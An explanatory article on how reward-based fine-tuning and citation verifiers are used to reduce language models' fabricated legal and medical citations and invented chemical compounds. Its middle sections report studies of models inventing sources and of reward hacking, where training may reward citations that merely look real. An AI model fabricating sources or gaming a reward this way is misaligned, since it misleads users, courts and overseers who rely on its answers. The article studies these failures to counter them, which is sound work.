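# Reward-based fine-tuning against fabricated citations and invented compounds in medicine and law

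## Fabricated sources, invented compounds and how reward training works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. The resulting prose is fluent, but it sometimes cites court cases or medical papers that do not exist, or describes chemical compounds that nobody has ever made. Developers and judges call this hallucination. Reward-based fine-tuning is one way to reduce it. After a model's initial training, developers give it many questions, score its answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score depends on whether the cases, papers and compounds in an answer are real, the model should learn to invent fewer of them.

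The problem has been most public in the courts. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer defending Affable Avenue in a trademark suit, filed a brief in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist. Feldman gave that count himself to correct Judge Katherine Polk Failla when she put the share at a quarter, according to her opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* of 5 February 2026. He had AI programs review the brief in three rounds but checked none of the citations himself. Two later filings contained more false citations. Failla struck his submissions and entered default judgment against his client, and in October 2026 she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, as National Law Review (2026) reports.

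### Four kinds of error

A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or paper that does not exist. Feldman's last brief cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC" at 908 F.3d 49, which means page 49 of volume 908 in a series of federal appeal reports. That page belongs to *United States v. Camara*, an appeal against a criminal conviction. A case with nearly the same name as the one Feldman cited is in a different series and concerns credit reporting. So a program would have found a real decision if it had looked up only the number or searched loosely for the name.

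A reference can also point to a real source but get details wrong. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly found references that gave a real paper's title and first author but invented the coauthors. Some answers paired a real title with the database number of an unrelated paper. For example, a study of fat tissue and the heart was listed with the number of a paper on orthodontics. In law, the wrong detail may be the court. Judge Nina Wang found such errors in *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, in an order of 30 September 2026 concerning a man who represented himself.

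Wang distinguished them from citations that correctly identified a real case but misstated its content. In one instance, according to National Law Review, the filing stated the opposite of what the court had held. This is an unsupportive citation, meaning one whose source is real but does not support the claim attached to it. The reference itself looks correct, so the error surfaces only when somebody reads the opinion. False quotations from real cases are also unsupportive citations. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer for another defendant listed eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman attributed to them. Wang struck Miller's objections and refused him leave to file corrected ones, though she had only inferred the use of AI from the look of the citations. She ordered him to say whether he had used it.

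The fourth error, an invented compound, is a chemical name or structure presented as a known substance when the substance is either unknown or impossible. Chemists often write structures as text in a notation named SMILES, in which CCO stands for ethanol. A model asked for the structure of a hydrocarbon might answer CC(C)(C)(C)C. The brackets are correctly placed and the line looks normal, but it gives one carbon atom five bonds, and carbon forms four. Without one of the bracketed Cs, the line would describe neopentane, a known gas. Other invented compounds follow the rules of bonding and are possible on paper, but no chemist has reported them.

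LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms, sorted 3,609 documented errors in court filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. These figures are rough, and because nonexistent cases are the easiest to notice, the true share of the other errors is probably higher.

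### How often it happens now

The studies count different things (citations, answers, court decisions, published papers), and their percentages do not compare directly.

The lowest recent fabrication rates come from statute law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from decided Thai cases, both from memory and with a tool that searches the statutes in force. From memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the citations they gave, and GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. With the search tool, the rates for the 13 proprietary models were at or near zero. Statutes are an easy test, though, because their sections are numbered in sequence and a wrong guess will often match a section that exists. Answers without invented citations can also fall short in other ways. The best model, with the search tool, scored 7.78 out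 of 10 on the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT service and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting US case citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases, so these rates exclude real cases that do not support the claim they are cited for. Newer models also put more citations into each document, which gives clerks more to check. The study does not cover the stronger models that have since replaced GPT-5.1.

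Search tools have not always helped as much as in the Thai test. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, even though they search a case database before answering. That figure is now dated, and it is a rate per question that includes misstatements of real law. For academic references, *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 14.23% to 94.93% were invalid across 13 models, and that switching on web search had no consistent effect. The Thai tool probably helped more because it covered every section in force, while a web search may not find the record of the paper in question.

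Without search, the 2026 fabrication figures are far worse in medicine than in law. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it in full. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that none of four bibliographic indexes contained. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time; 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and fabricated 13.0%. No model got every bibliographic detail right in more than 54.6% of its answers.

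This test is harsh, and the study is a preprint. The prompt required a complete reference for one narrow claim, and in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference had itself been fabricated, so there was no original to recover. The newest model tested dates from May 2026. Topaz and colleagues did not test web search, and neither *NitiBench+* nor the study of ChatGPT's case citations covers medical references, so the fabrication rate for current models with search in medicine remains an open question.

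An analysis that *Nature* covered in November 2026 suggests the opposite. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 behaviours described in earlier papers, using the original prompts. The newest models almost never cited a nonexistent source. The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review, and prompts that 2023 models failed on may now be easy. Still, the result is consistent with the Thai figures. Most plausibly, the strongest models of late 2026 seldom invent a source on an ordinary request, while older and cheaper models, which many people still use, often do.

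The damage that reaches the courts is easier to count. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues wrote in June that such filings were growing steadily, but the counts for the later quarters do not fit that. The decline is uncertain, however, because decisions trail filings (by more than seven months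 in *Flycatcher*) and Charlotin may yet add cases to the recent quarters.

The medical literature showed no such fall when Topaz's group last measured it. Their audit in *The Lancet* covered 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Journals publish months after authors submit, so these papers reflect models from 2025 or earlier. The group suspects language models caused the rise but does not rule out paper mills, which are businesses that sell bogus manuscripts, or changes in indexing.

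### Why a model can write a reference it has not stored

During its initial training, a model adjusts billions of numerical weights to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. The form of a legal citation, with two parties, a volume, a series, a page, a court and a year, appears in that text millions of times. Most individual cases appear only a handful of times. The model therefore learns the form and its loose regularities well, but may barely learn which page number belongs to a particular case.

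The model writes a citation one token at a time, without looking anything up. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a famous case, nearly all the probability goes to the true volume and page. For an obscure one, it is spread over many plausible numbers, and the model picks one just as readily. The resulting citation can still be right in every general respect. Feldman's invented appeal is dated 2018, and volume 908 of the cited series does contain decisions from 2018. His invented trial decision names the federal district court in Washington, and the page he gave does contain a decision of that court, but from 2014, not 2012 as he wrote.

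The pattern of errors in academic references fits this account. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that fabricated references often combine real author names with fictitious titles, and later evidence that models fabricate more on subjects with sparse training data. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, models reproduced first authors, whose names recur wherever other papers cite the work, more accurately than coauthors. When given passages that already had fabricated references in print, the models generally invented different ones.

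That explains how a model can invent a reference, but not why it does so instead of stating that it has none. Scoring is part of the reason. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, summarizes an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that common training and test procedures reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn none, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and a refusal earns nothing, so a model scores best on average by always guessing.

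### Training with a reward

Developers who want to change a model's behaviour usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers token by token. SFT can teach the model the form of a well-referenced answer, but it uses only the examples and doesn't mark anything the model makes up as bad. Reward-based fine-tuning instead trains the model on answers it has written itself.

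A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. Each round starts with a prompt, say a request for a decision that supports some argument. The model writes several answers to it, known as rollouts, with enough randomness that they differ. Then something has to score them. It may be a verifier, a program that checks the answer against a database, a supplied text or a fixed rule, or it may be a reward model, a second trained model that estimates quality and can be wrong. If the scores are r_1 to r_G for a group of G answers, the method computes for each answer an advantage:

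A_i = (r_i − mean of group) / standard deviation of group

If two of eight answers cite a real case and score 1, and the other six cite an invented one and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each good answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each bad one about −0.58. If seven answers had been good, the single bad one would have received about −2.65, so the rarer a fabrication is within its group, the more strongly training pushes against it. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so what matters is the size of the rewards for different outcomes relative to one another.

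The update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. For each token, the method divides its probability under the model being updated by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, typically above 1.2 or below 0.8, the token stops contributing to the update, so that one lucky group cannot change the model too much. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, trains an extra network to estimate how good an answer should be, while GRPO uses the group's average instead.

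A second limit on how far the model can change applies throughout training. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract a penalty, β × D_KL, from the quantity that training maximizes. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero while the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the trained model assigns more probability to text that the starting model would rarely produce. The penalty protects fluency and general skills, which the reward may not measure. It also limits reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that raise the score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. The model barely changes if β is too high and can drift a long way towards whatever scores well if β is too low. Some later versions of the method drop the penalty.

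If all eight answers cite invented cases, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The basic version of the formula also assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so when an answer with nine real references and one false one scores well, training reinforces the false reference along with the rest.

The reward also carries little information about law or medicine. A score of zero marks a case as invented but does not supply the right one. This training can teach a model to prefer references it already reproduces reliably, to decline more often, or to use a search tool better. It can hardly teach the model a case that none of its rollouts mentions.

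Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, avoids the repeated sampling and scoring. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one ranked above the other, and train the model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model. DPO is simpler to run and needs less computation, but in its basic form the pairs stay fixed, so training doesn't correct new kinds of error that the model starts to make along the way.

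## What happens to fabrication when training does not check sources

After initial training, developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through post-training, a combination of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and several kinds of reward-based fine-tuning. Most of this training never checks whether a reference exists, and it may leave fabrication unchanged or increase it. If fabrication increases, a reward for real citations has to counteract the effect of the other training as well as supply the missing check.

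### Scoring that never credits "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the theoretical case for an increase in fabrication. It starts with initial training, where learning to predict text well leads to some false output. If a fact appears only once in the training text and no pattern connects it to other facts, the model has little basis for telling the true version from false ones. The share of such facts is a rough lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, a model that has had only initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The page number of a rarely cited case is a similar fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound, partly in response to invented article titles.

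The bound applies only to models straight out of initial training. A system that answered from a fixed list of known facts, and otherwise wrote "I don't know", would never hallucinate, and post-training could move a model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules encourage guessing instead, because they reward a lucky guess and give nothing for admitting ignorance. The same holds for a model with a search tool, because guessing still has the better expected score when the search finds nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

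"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 0.75, it loses three (the paper prints two, which does not fit its own formula).

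This argument is about benchmarks, and developers do not necessarily train on benchmark scores. Post-training also corrects some errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Under the theory, any reward of this form creates an incentive to guess, but the theory includes no estimate of how much ordinary post-training changes the number of invented citations.

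### A test on citations

Naboulsi measured that change in a preprint of November 2026. He had publicly registered his hypotheses, statistical models and decision rules in May, before any model answered a question. He hypothesised that fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking. Raters and reward models seldom check sources but favour answers that look well sourced, so training may reward convincing references whether or not they are real. The usual, simpler explanation is that the model cannot recall the source and writes the most plausible substitute.

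His 900 questions are split equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known sources, 100 concern real but obscure ones (with 2 to 49 citations), and 100 have no real source. To check that no source existed, he searched four databases for titles within three character edits of each made-up title, and dropped any candidate with even a partial match. A second program compared the meaning of the remaining candidates with the closest search results and dropped those that were too similar. In a trial, it caught all 30 known near-duplicates but also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were merely related, so it is more likely to discard a good question than to keep a bad one.

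Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They came from three families of open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Each family had a base model, fresh from initial training, and versions after SFT, after DPO and at final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone
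- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs and no mention of sources

The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. A program looked up each one in bibliographic and case-law databases. When it could not confirm a source, a language model with web search classified the citation. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and an answer without citations counted as clean. Naboulsi left out the few answers whose only citations could not be verified.

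The database lookups were too lenient. He checked 20 citations that the lookups had confirmed and found that 8 were fabricated. So he had the judge re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations, and he reports each main result with and without this correction.

For obscure sources, his statistical model puts the fabrication rate at 4.8% of answers from base models and 56.7% from final releases. The raw rates, over all questions and prompts, also rose in every family:

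| Answers with at least one fabricated citation | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu-3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu-3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

SFT, which uses no reward, produces the largest increase. DPO adds 12 to 16 points, and the last stage adds almost nothing. This fits poorly with a theory in which the reward causes most of the damage.

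Much of the rise also reflects how often the models cite. The OLMo-2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, and the final release did so in 76.3%. Dividing the fabrication rates by these shares shows that about 62% of the base model's answers with citations contained a fabricated one, compared with about 64% for the final release. For the larger Tülu-3 model, the figure is about 48% for both the base model and the final release. Only the smaller Tülu-3 model clearly got worse, from about 44% to 66%, and its final release also put more citations into each answer, which gave it more chances to fabricate one. These comparisons are rough because the base models may cite on different questions than the final releases do. Still, they suggest that post-training mainly taught these models to give citations and did little to make the citations real.

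### What the prompt changes

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt, not the model's weights. When the prompt included a request for two citations, the post-trained checkpoints' fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. The base models' rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. The difference between the two changes, the interaction, is 47.8 percentage points (33.5 without the correction) and was similar in all three fields.

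Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, which brought the interaction to 41.5 points. Fabrication still rose by about 40 points among the post-trained models, but it barely fell among the base models. One of the new checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated in 47.8% of its answers to the plain question and 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. He does not know why it behaves like a post-trained model.

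A request for citations might simply lead to longer answers, which have room for more citations. The prompt for three detailed paragraphs controlled for this. With that prompt, 45.5% of the post-trained checkpoints' answers contained fabrication, 28.4 points lower than with the citation request (12.6 points lower without the correction). Length therefore accounts for only part of the rise.

Naboulsi registered a prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most steeply on obscure sources, where an answer exists but the model can hardly recall it. The prediction failed. With each training stage, the odds of fabrication rose 9% more for obscure sources than for well-known ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% less to 21% more, which is compatible with no difference. He had run only 12 of the 23 checkpoints he planned, which gave the test a 73% chance of detecting the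 effect he expected. With 15 checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimate turned slightly negative. This counts against the idea that training teaches models to fabricate selectively on hard questions. It counts less against the idea that training rewards every reference, real or not, because that reward would apply equally to all questions.

To test whether such an incentive is plausible, Naboulsi built a small preference model that scores answers only on surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and journals look. He trained it on Tülu-3 answers and tested it on OLMo-2, where it preferred the final release's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. In pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference shrank to 51.6% and nearly all of the pairs were ties, so the model was rewarding the number of citations. Naboulsi did not test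 a reward model that any developer had used, although some rewards for legal answers score citation-like surface features.

Plain instruction-following could produce the same results. Post-training teaches models to do what the user asks, and a model that cannot check its sources may invent two references when asked for them, without exploiting any flaw in a reward. The prompt that permitted uncertainty fits this explanation, because the models followed that instruction too. Across all twelve checkpoints, it cut fabrication on obscure sources from 29.4% to 8.2%, and on questions with no real source from 55.0% to 13.9%.

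Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier to detect fabrication from the smaller Tülu-3 model's internal activations while the model processed its own citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation from questions outside its training set, the classifier ranked them correctly 88.6% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The activations therefore contain some information that training might use, but this does not establish that the model represents a citation as false.

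He answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether fake citations are reward hacking. He compared finished checkpoints and never changed a reward during training, so he cannot attribute the rise to the reward.

The differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates. Naboulsi labelled all the hand-checked citations himself, with no second annotator. In a sample of 150, the judge flagged 78% of the fabrications, and about a fifth of the citations it flagged were real. Partway through the study, the share of citations it flagged jumped from 37% to 49% and stayed there, for reasons he could not establish. He found no sign that the shift affected some training stages more than others.

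All fifteen checkpoints are open-weight models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented almost no statutes in the Thai test, which suggests that newer post-training does not necessarily have the same effect.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, go through much more reinforcement learning than the Tülu-3 models did. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, NeurIPS 2025) compared six reasoning models with six counterparts that lacked this training. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of questions truthfully and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, 45.2%. On HaluEval, where a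 model must pick the correct one of two answers, V3 scored 70.6% and R1 scored 51.8%. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to a faulty step in its reasoning.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's output, without reinforcement learning of their own. The full results in the preprint version, *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also include scores far below chance. One 7-billion-parameter imitator picked the right HaluEval answer 11.6% of the time, when random guessing would average 50%. Many of its failures were probably incomplete or unreadable answers, which are weak evidence of hallucination. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests, so the decline is not universal.

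Li and Ng give three reasons why a reward for the final answer alone could lead to hallucination:

- **Erratic updates.** In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, only correct answers produce a learning signal. If the model is right with probability p, the standard deviation of the update is about √((1 − p)/p) times its average. At p = 1% that is nearly ten times, so training lurches between no signal and a very large one.
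- **Forced variety.** A model that is rarely right has to keep trying different answers to find one that scores, and more varied answers include more false ones.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero every time, so it receives no signal to change.

Erratic updates and dead ends explain why training might fail to remove errors, but not why it would add new ones. GRPO also reduces both problems because it makes wrong answers less likely whenever another answer in the group succeeds. Forced variety could plausibly increase hallucination, but the researchers argue this without measuring the effect. Reinforcement learning can also make a model less likely to refuse questions it cannot answer, which would increase fabrication.

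### Scoring each step

Their remedy is factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), which changes GRPO in two ways. Each factual training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. A small trained model compares every sentence of the reasoning with those passages and scores it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The answer's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final result is correct. A correct answer with two supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral would receive 1 + (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25. Since the averages usually differ between answers, a group in which every final answer is wrong can still produce a learning signal.

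FSPO also changes the advantage, which basic GRPO sets once for the whole answer. It reverses the advantage's sign for any sentence whose score disagrees with it. If the answer's advantage is +0.8, the tokens of a contradicted sentence get −0.8, and if it is −0.8, the tokens of a supported sentence get +0.8. Neutral sentences keep the original value. With a suitable check, the same rule could penalize one invented case among nine real ones, though Li and Ng did not try this.

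Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 2,000 factual questions with passages and about 8,500 mathematics problems, the latter graded only on the final answer. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, a Chinese test. The other two models gained between 14.7 and 30.4 points on these tests. The Qwen base model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, also rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Using 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 did not raise HaluEval scores further.

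Some of this improvement would probably have come from any reinforcement learning on the same data, if only because the models learned the required answer format. The better comparison is with plain GRPO, which scored lower than FSPO on HaluEval and MATH-500 during training, as did GRPO with the sentence scores in the reward but without the change of sign. Li and Ng show these comparisons only as curves for one model, so the benefit of FSPO itself is hard to quantify.

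None of the FSPO tests involved producing a citation, so the results are indirect evidence about invented sources. FSPO also needs a reliable passage for every factual training question. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), a later paper on hallucination in reasoning, criticizes FSPO and similar methods for depending largely on external knowledge to detect errors. This dependence is hard to avoid for citations, because the text of a reference alone does not show whether the case or paper exists.

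## Checking whether a citation exists

To check whether a paper exists, a program has to search an index of published work. Models seldom reproduce a reference exactly, so the program needs a rule for how close a match must be. A bad rule accepts invented papers or rejects real ones. Every index also has gaps, so a search can miss a real paper.

### Matching a reference to a record

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool that compares references with three scholarly indexes. It first searches CrossRef, which holds records for over 140 million works, each with a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that points to the work online. The tool retrieves the three best matches. If the top match scores below 70 or any detail doesn't match, it also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. When all three indexes list the same two or more authors, the score rises by 10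 points. The tool flags a name as a possible fabrication if only some of the indexes list it, so an incomplete record in one index can make a real author look invented.

For a Stanford course project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, adapted the tool into a Python program that could score a model's answers during training. The program handles each answer as follows:

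1. A parser finds the numbered entries under a heading such as "References" and extracts their details.
2. The program checks whether it has already looked up the same reference. Different answers to one question often cite the same paper, so this saves searches.
3. If the reference includes a DOI, the program retrieves the record for that DOI. The reference gets 100 if the titles match and 50, a failing score, if they do not.
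4. If the reference has no DOI, or the DOI lookup fails, the program searches CrossRef and OpenAlex by title and author.
5. It scores the records it finds and accepts or rejects the best one.

The score in the last step is:

score = (2t + a)/3 + year bonus + 0.3j

Here t, a and j measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the reference's title, authors and journal match the record. The year bonus is 40 points for the exact year, 15 if the year is off by one and 5 if it is off by two. The program caps the score at 100 for CrossRef records and at 90 for OpenAlex records, which are less reliable. To pass, a reference needs a score of at least 70 and a title similarity above 70.

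The program measures similarity in two ways and keeps the higher result. One measure is the number of words that appear in both strings, divided by the number that appear in either. The other uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − distance / length of the longer string)

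In 2014, Emma Halmos and colleagues published "A diet low in FODMAPs reduces symptoms of irritable bowel syndrome" in *Gastroenterology*. If a model cites this paper without a DOI and gives the year as 2015, the title, authors and journal still match. The score is 100 + 15 + 30 = 145, which the program caps at 100, so the reference passes despite the wrong year.

Now suppose the model invents a paper, "FODMAP restriction and bone density in adolescent athletes", and gives it the same authors, journal and year. The search might return the real 2014 paper as the closest record. If the title similarity is 30, the score is (60 + 100)/3 + 40 + 30, or about 123, which is far above 70. Only the separate rule for titles stops the reference from passing.

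The title rule is not strict either. If the model instead cites "A diet low in gluten reduces symptoms of irritable bowel syndrome", the title is seven edits away from the real one, which is 66 characters long, so the similarity is 89 and the reference passes. Yet Halmos and colleagues published no such paper, and the title makes a claim about a different diet.

A correct title also outweighs almost everything else. With the right title and year, a reference scores at least 67 + 40 = 107 before the cap, even if the model invented the journal and every author. Topaz and colleagues often found references with a real title and invented coauthors, and this program would pass most of them. Abbonato's original is stricter about authors and subtracts half a point for each point of author similarity below 100, so a perfect title with no matching author scores 50, before further deductions for the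 mismatch.

Goyal's sample answers contain a likely example. The program accepted a reference to a 2003 article by Spiller in *Nature Reviews Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. At least one detail of the reference must be wrong, because that journal began in 2004, under another name.

### How often the check is wrong

Goyal tested the program on 47 references already known to be real or fabricated. It accepted no fabricated references and wrongly rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. The typical false rejections were conference papers, preprints without a journal version, and papers with short titles.

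The sample is too small for zero false acceptances to be reassuring. The program passed 35 references, so at most 12 were fabrications, or about nine once false rejections are excluded. A program that accepts 22% of fabrications would still catch all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78 to the power of 12). The 95% upper bound on the false acceptance rate is therefore about 22% for 12 fabrications and, by the same calculation, 28% for nine. These bounds are not in Goyal's paper. Goyal's argument that plausible style cannot fool a fixed rule holds for a wholly invented title, but a near copy of a real title can pass.

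The false rejection rate can be much higher than 7.7%, especially when the references come from PDF files. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) checked 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers on AI and classified 939 (17.0%) as "phantoms" that matched no record. He estimated that the true rate could be as high as 26.7%, because he could not verify another third of the citations either way. But by his own account, most of the phantoms were real papers his program had failed to match.

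Many of the phantoms came from errors in reading the references. İlter's pattern for recognizing DOIs allowed full stops and closing brackets, so it could include the punctuation after a DOI and produce one that doesn't resolve. PDF extraction cut other DOIs short, including 29 cases that kept only the first few characters of a preprint's identifier. It also ran words together, which made correct titles match less closely. İlter's own breakdown attributed 78.5% of the phantoms to such errors and only 5.1% to pure invention, but the headline rate included all of them.

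Scholarly indexes also have poor coverage of software repositories, technical reports and blog posts, which papers on AI often cite. A model in training writes plain text, so a verifier avoids most of the PDF errors, but it still can't find real sources that the indexes lack. A reward based on the verifier would probably make the model less likely to cite those sources.

A chatbot with web search can also check citations, without a fixed formula. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) mixed 10 nonexistent references and 10 with corrupted details into a set of 100 from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 nonexistent ones. Gemini Flash 3.5 missed one, whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Ali and Elawady do not report how many real references the chatbots flagged, and such false alarms can be the larger problem. The Decoder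 reports that in a test of the checking tool CiteAudit, GPT-5.2 caught many forgeries but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations.

### Looking up a case

A case citation is easier to look up than a paper because it works like an address. Liu and colleagues give the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". The case name is followed by the volume (997), the series (F.2d) and the first page (762). The pincite, 767, is the page that should support the lawyer's point, and the brackets give the court and year. A program can check each part separately, but all of them must belong to the same case.

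The main free resource for US cases is CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The database contained nearly ten million citations when Free Law Project (2024) launched an automated lookup service, and now contains 18.1 million, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. A user can submit about 50 pages of text at once. A parser named Eyecite extracts every citation, and the service returns the matching decisions. According to Vaquill AI's *CourtListener Citation Lookup API*, a vendor's guide, the service has separate codes for citations with no match, several matches or an unknown series of reports.

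A verifier must compare the names of the parties as well as the address, because an invented case can carry the address of a real one, as Feldman's appeal did. This comparison is prone to error because lawyers abbreviate party names in many ways. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a hands-on test of a commercial checker that uses CourtListener. The checker caught the reviewer's made-up citations but also rejected several real ones. Some of the real citations had abbreviated party names, such as "U.S. Dep't of Justice". Others had only a number from Westlaw, a commercial database, and for these the checker gave the same message as for the made-up cases.

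Courts do not select unpublished opinions for the printed reports, but lawyers may still cite them, usually by the number that Westlaw or its competitor Lexis assigned. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was still rare. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them (10.2%), mostly Westlaw and Lexis citations. A verifier that treated every missing case as an invention would therefore reject about one real citation in ten.

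If a lookup rejects 10% of real citations, most of its rejections will be wrong wherever fabrication is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 citations are fabricated and the lookup catches all of them. It also rejects 99 of the 990 real ones, so 99 of its 109 rejections are wrong. Fabrications are more common in a weak model's output during training, so a larger share of the rejections would be correct. But the wrong ones would still fall mainly on unpublished opinions, and the model could learn to avoid citing such opinions.

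A more capable checker can search further before flagging a citation as hallucinated. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as an agent with search tools, flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, because it often searched the web or CourtListener's full text first. It confirmed 40 of the citations this way and left 33 undecided.

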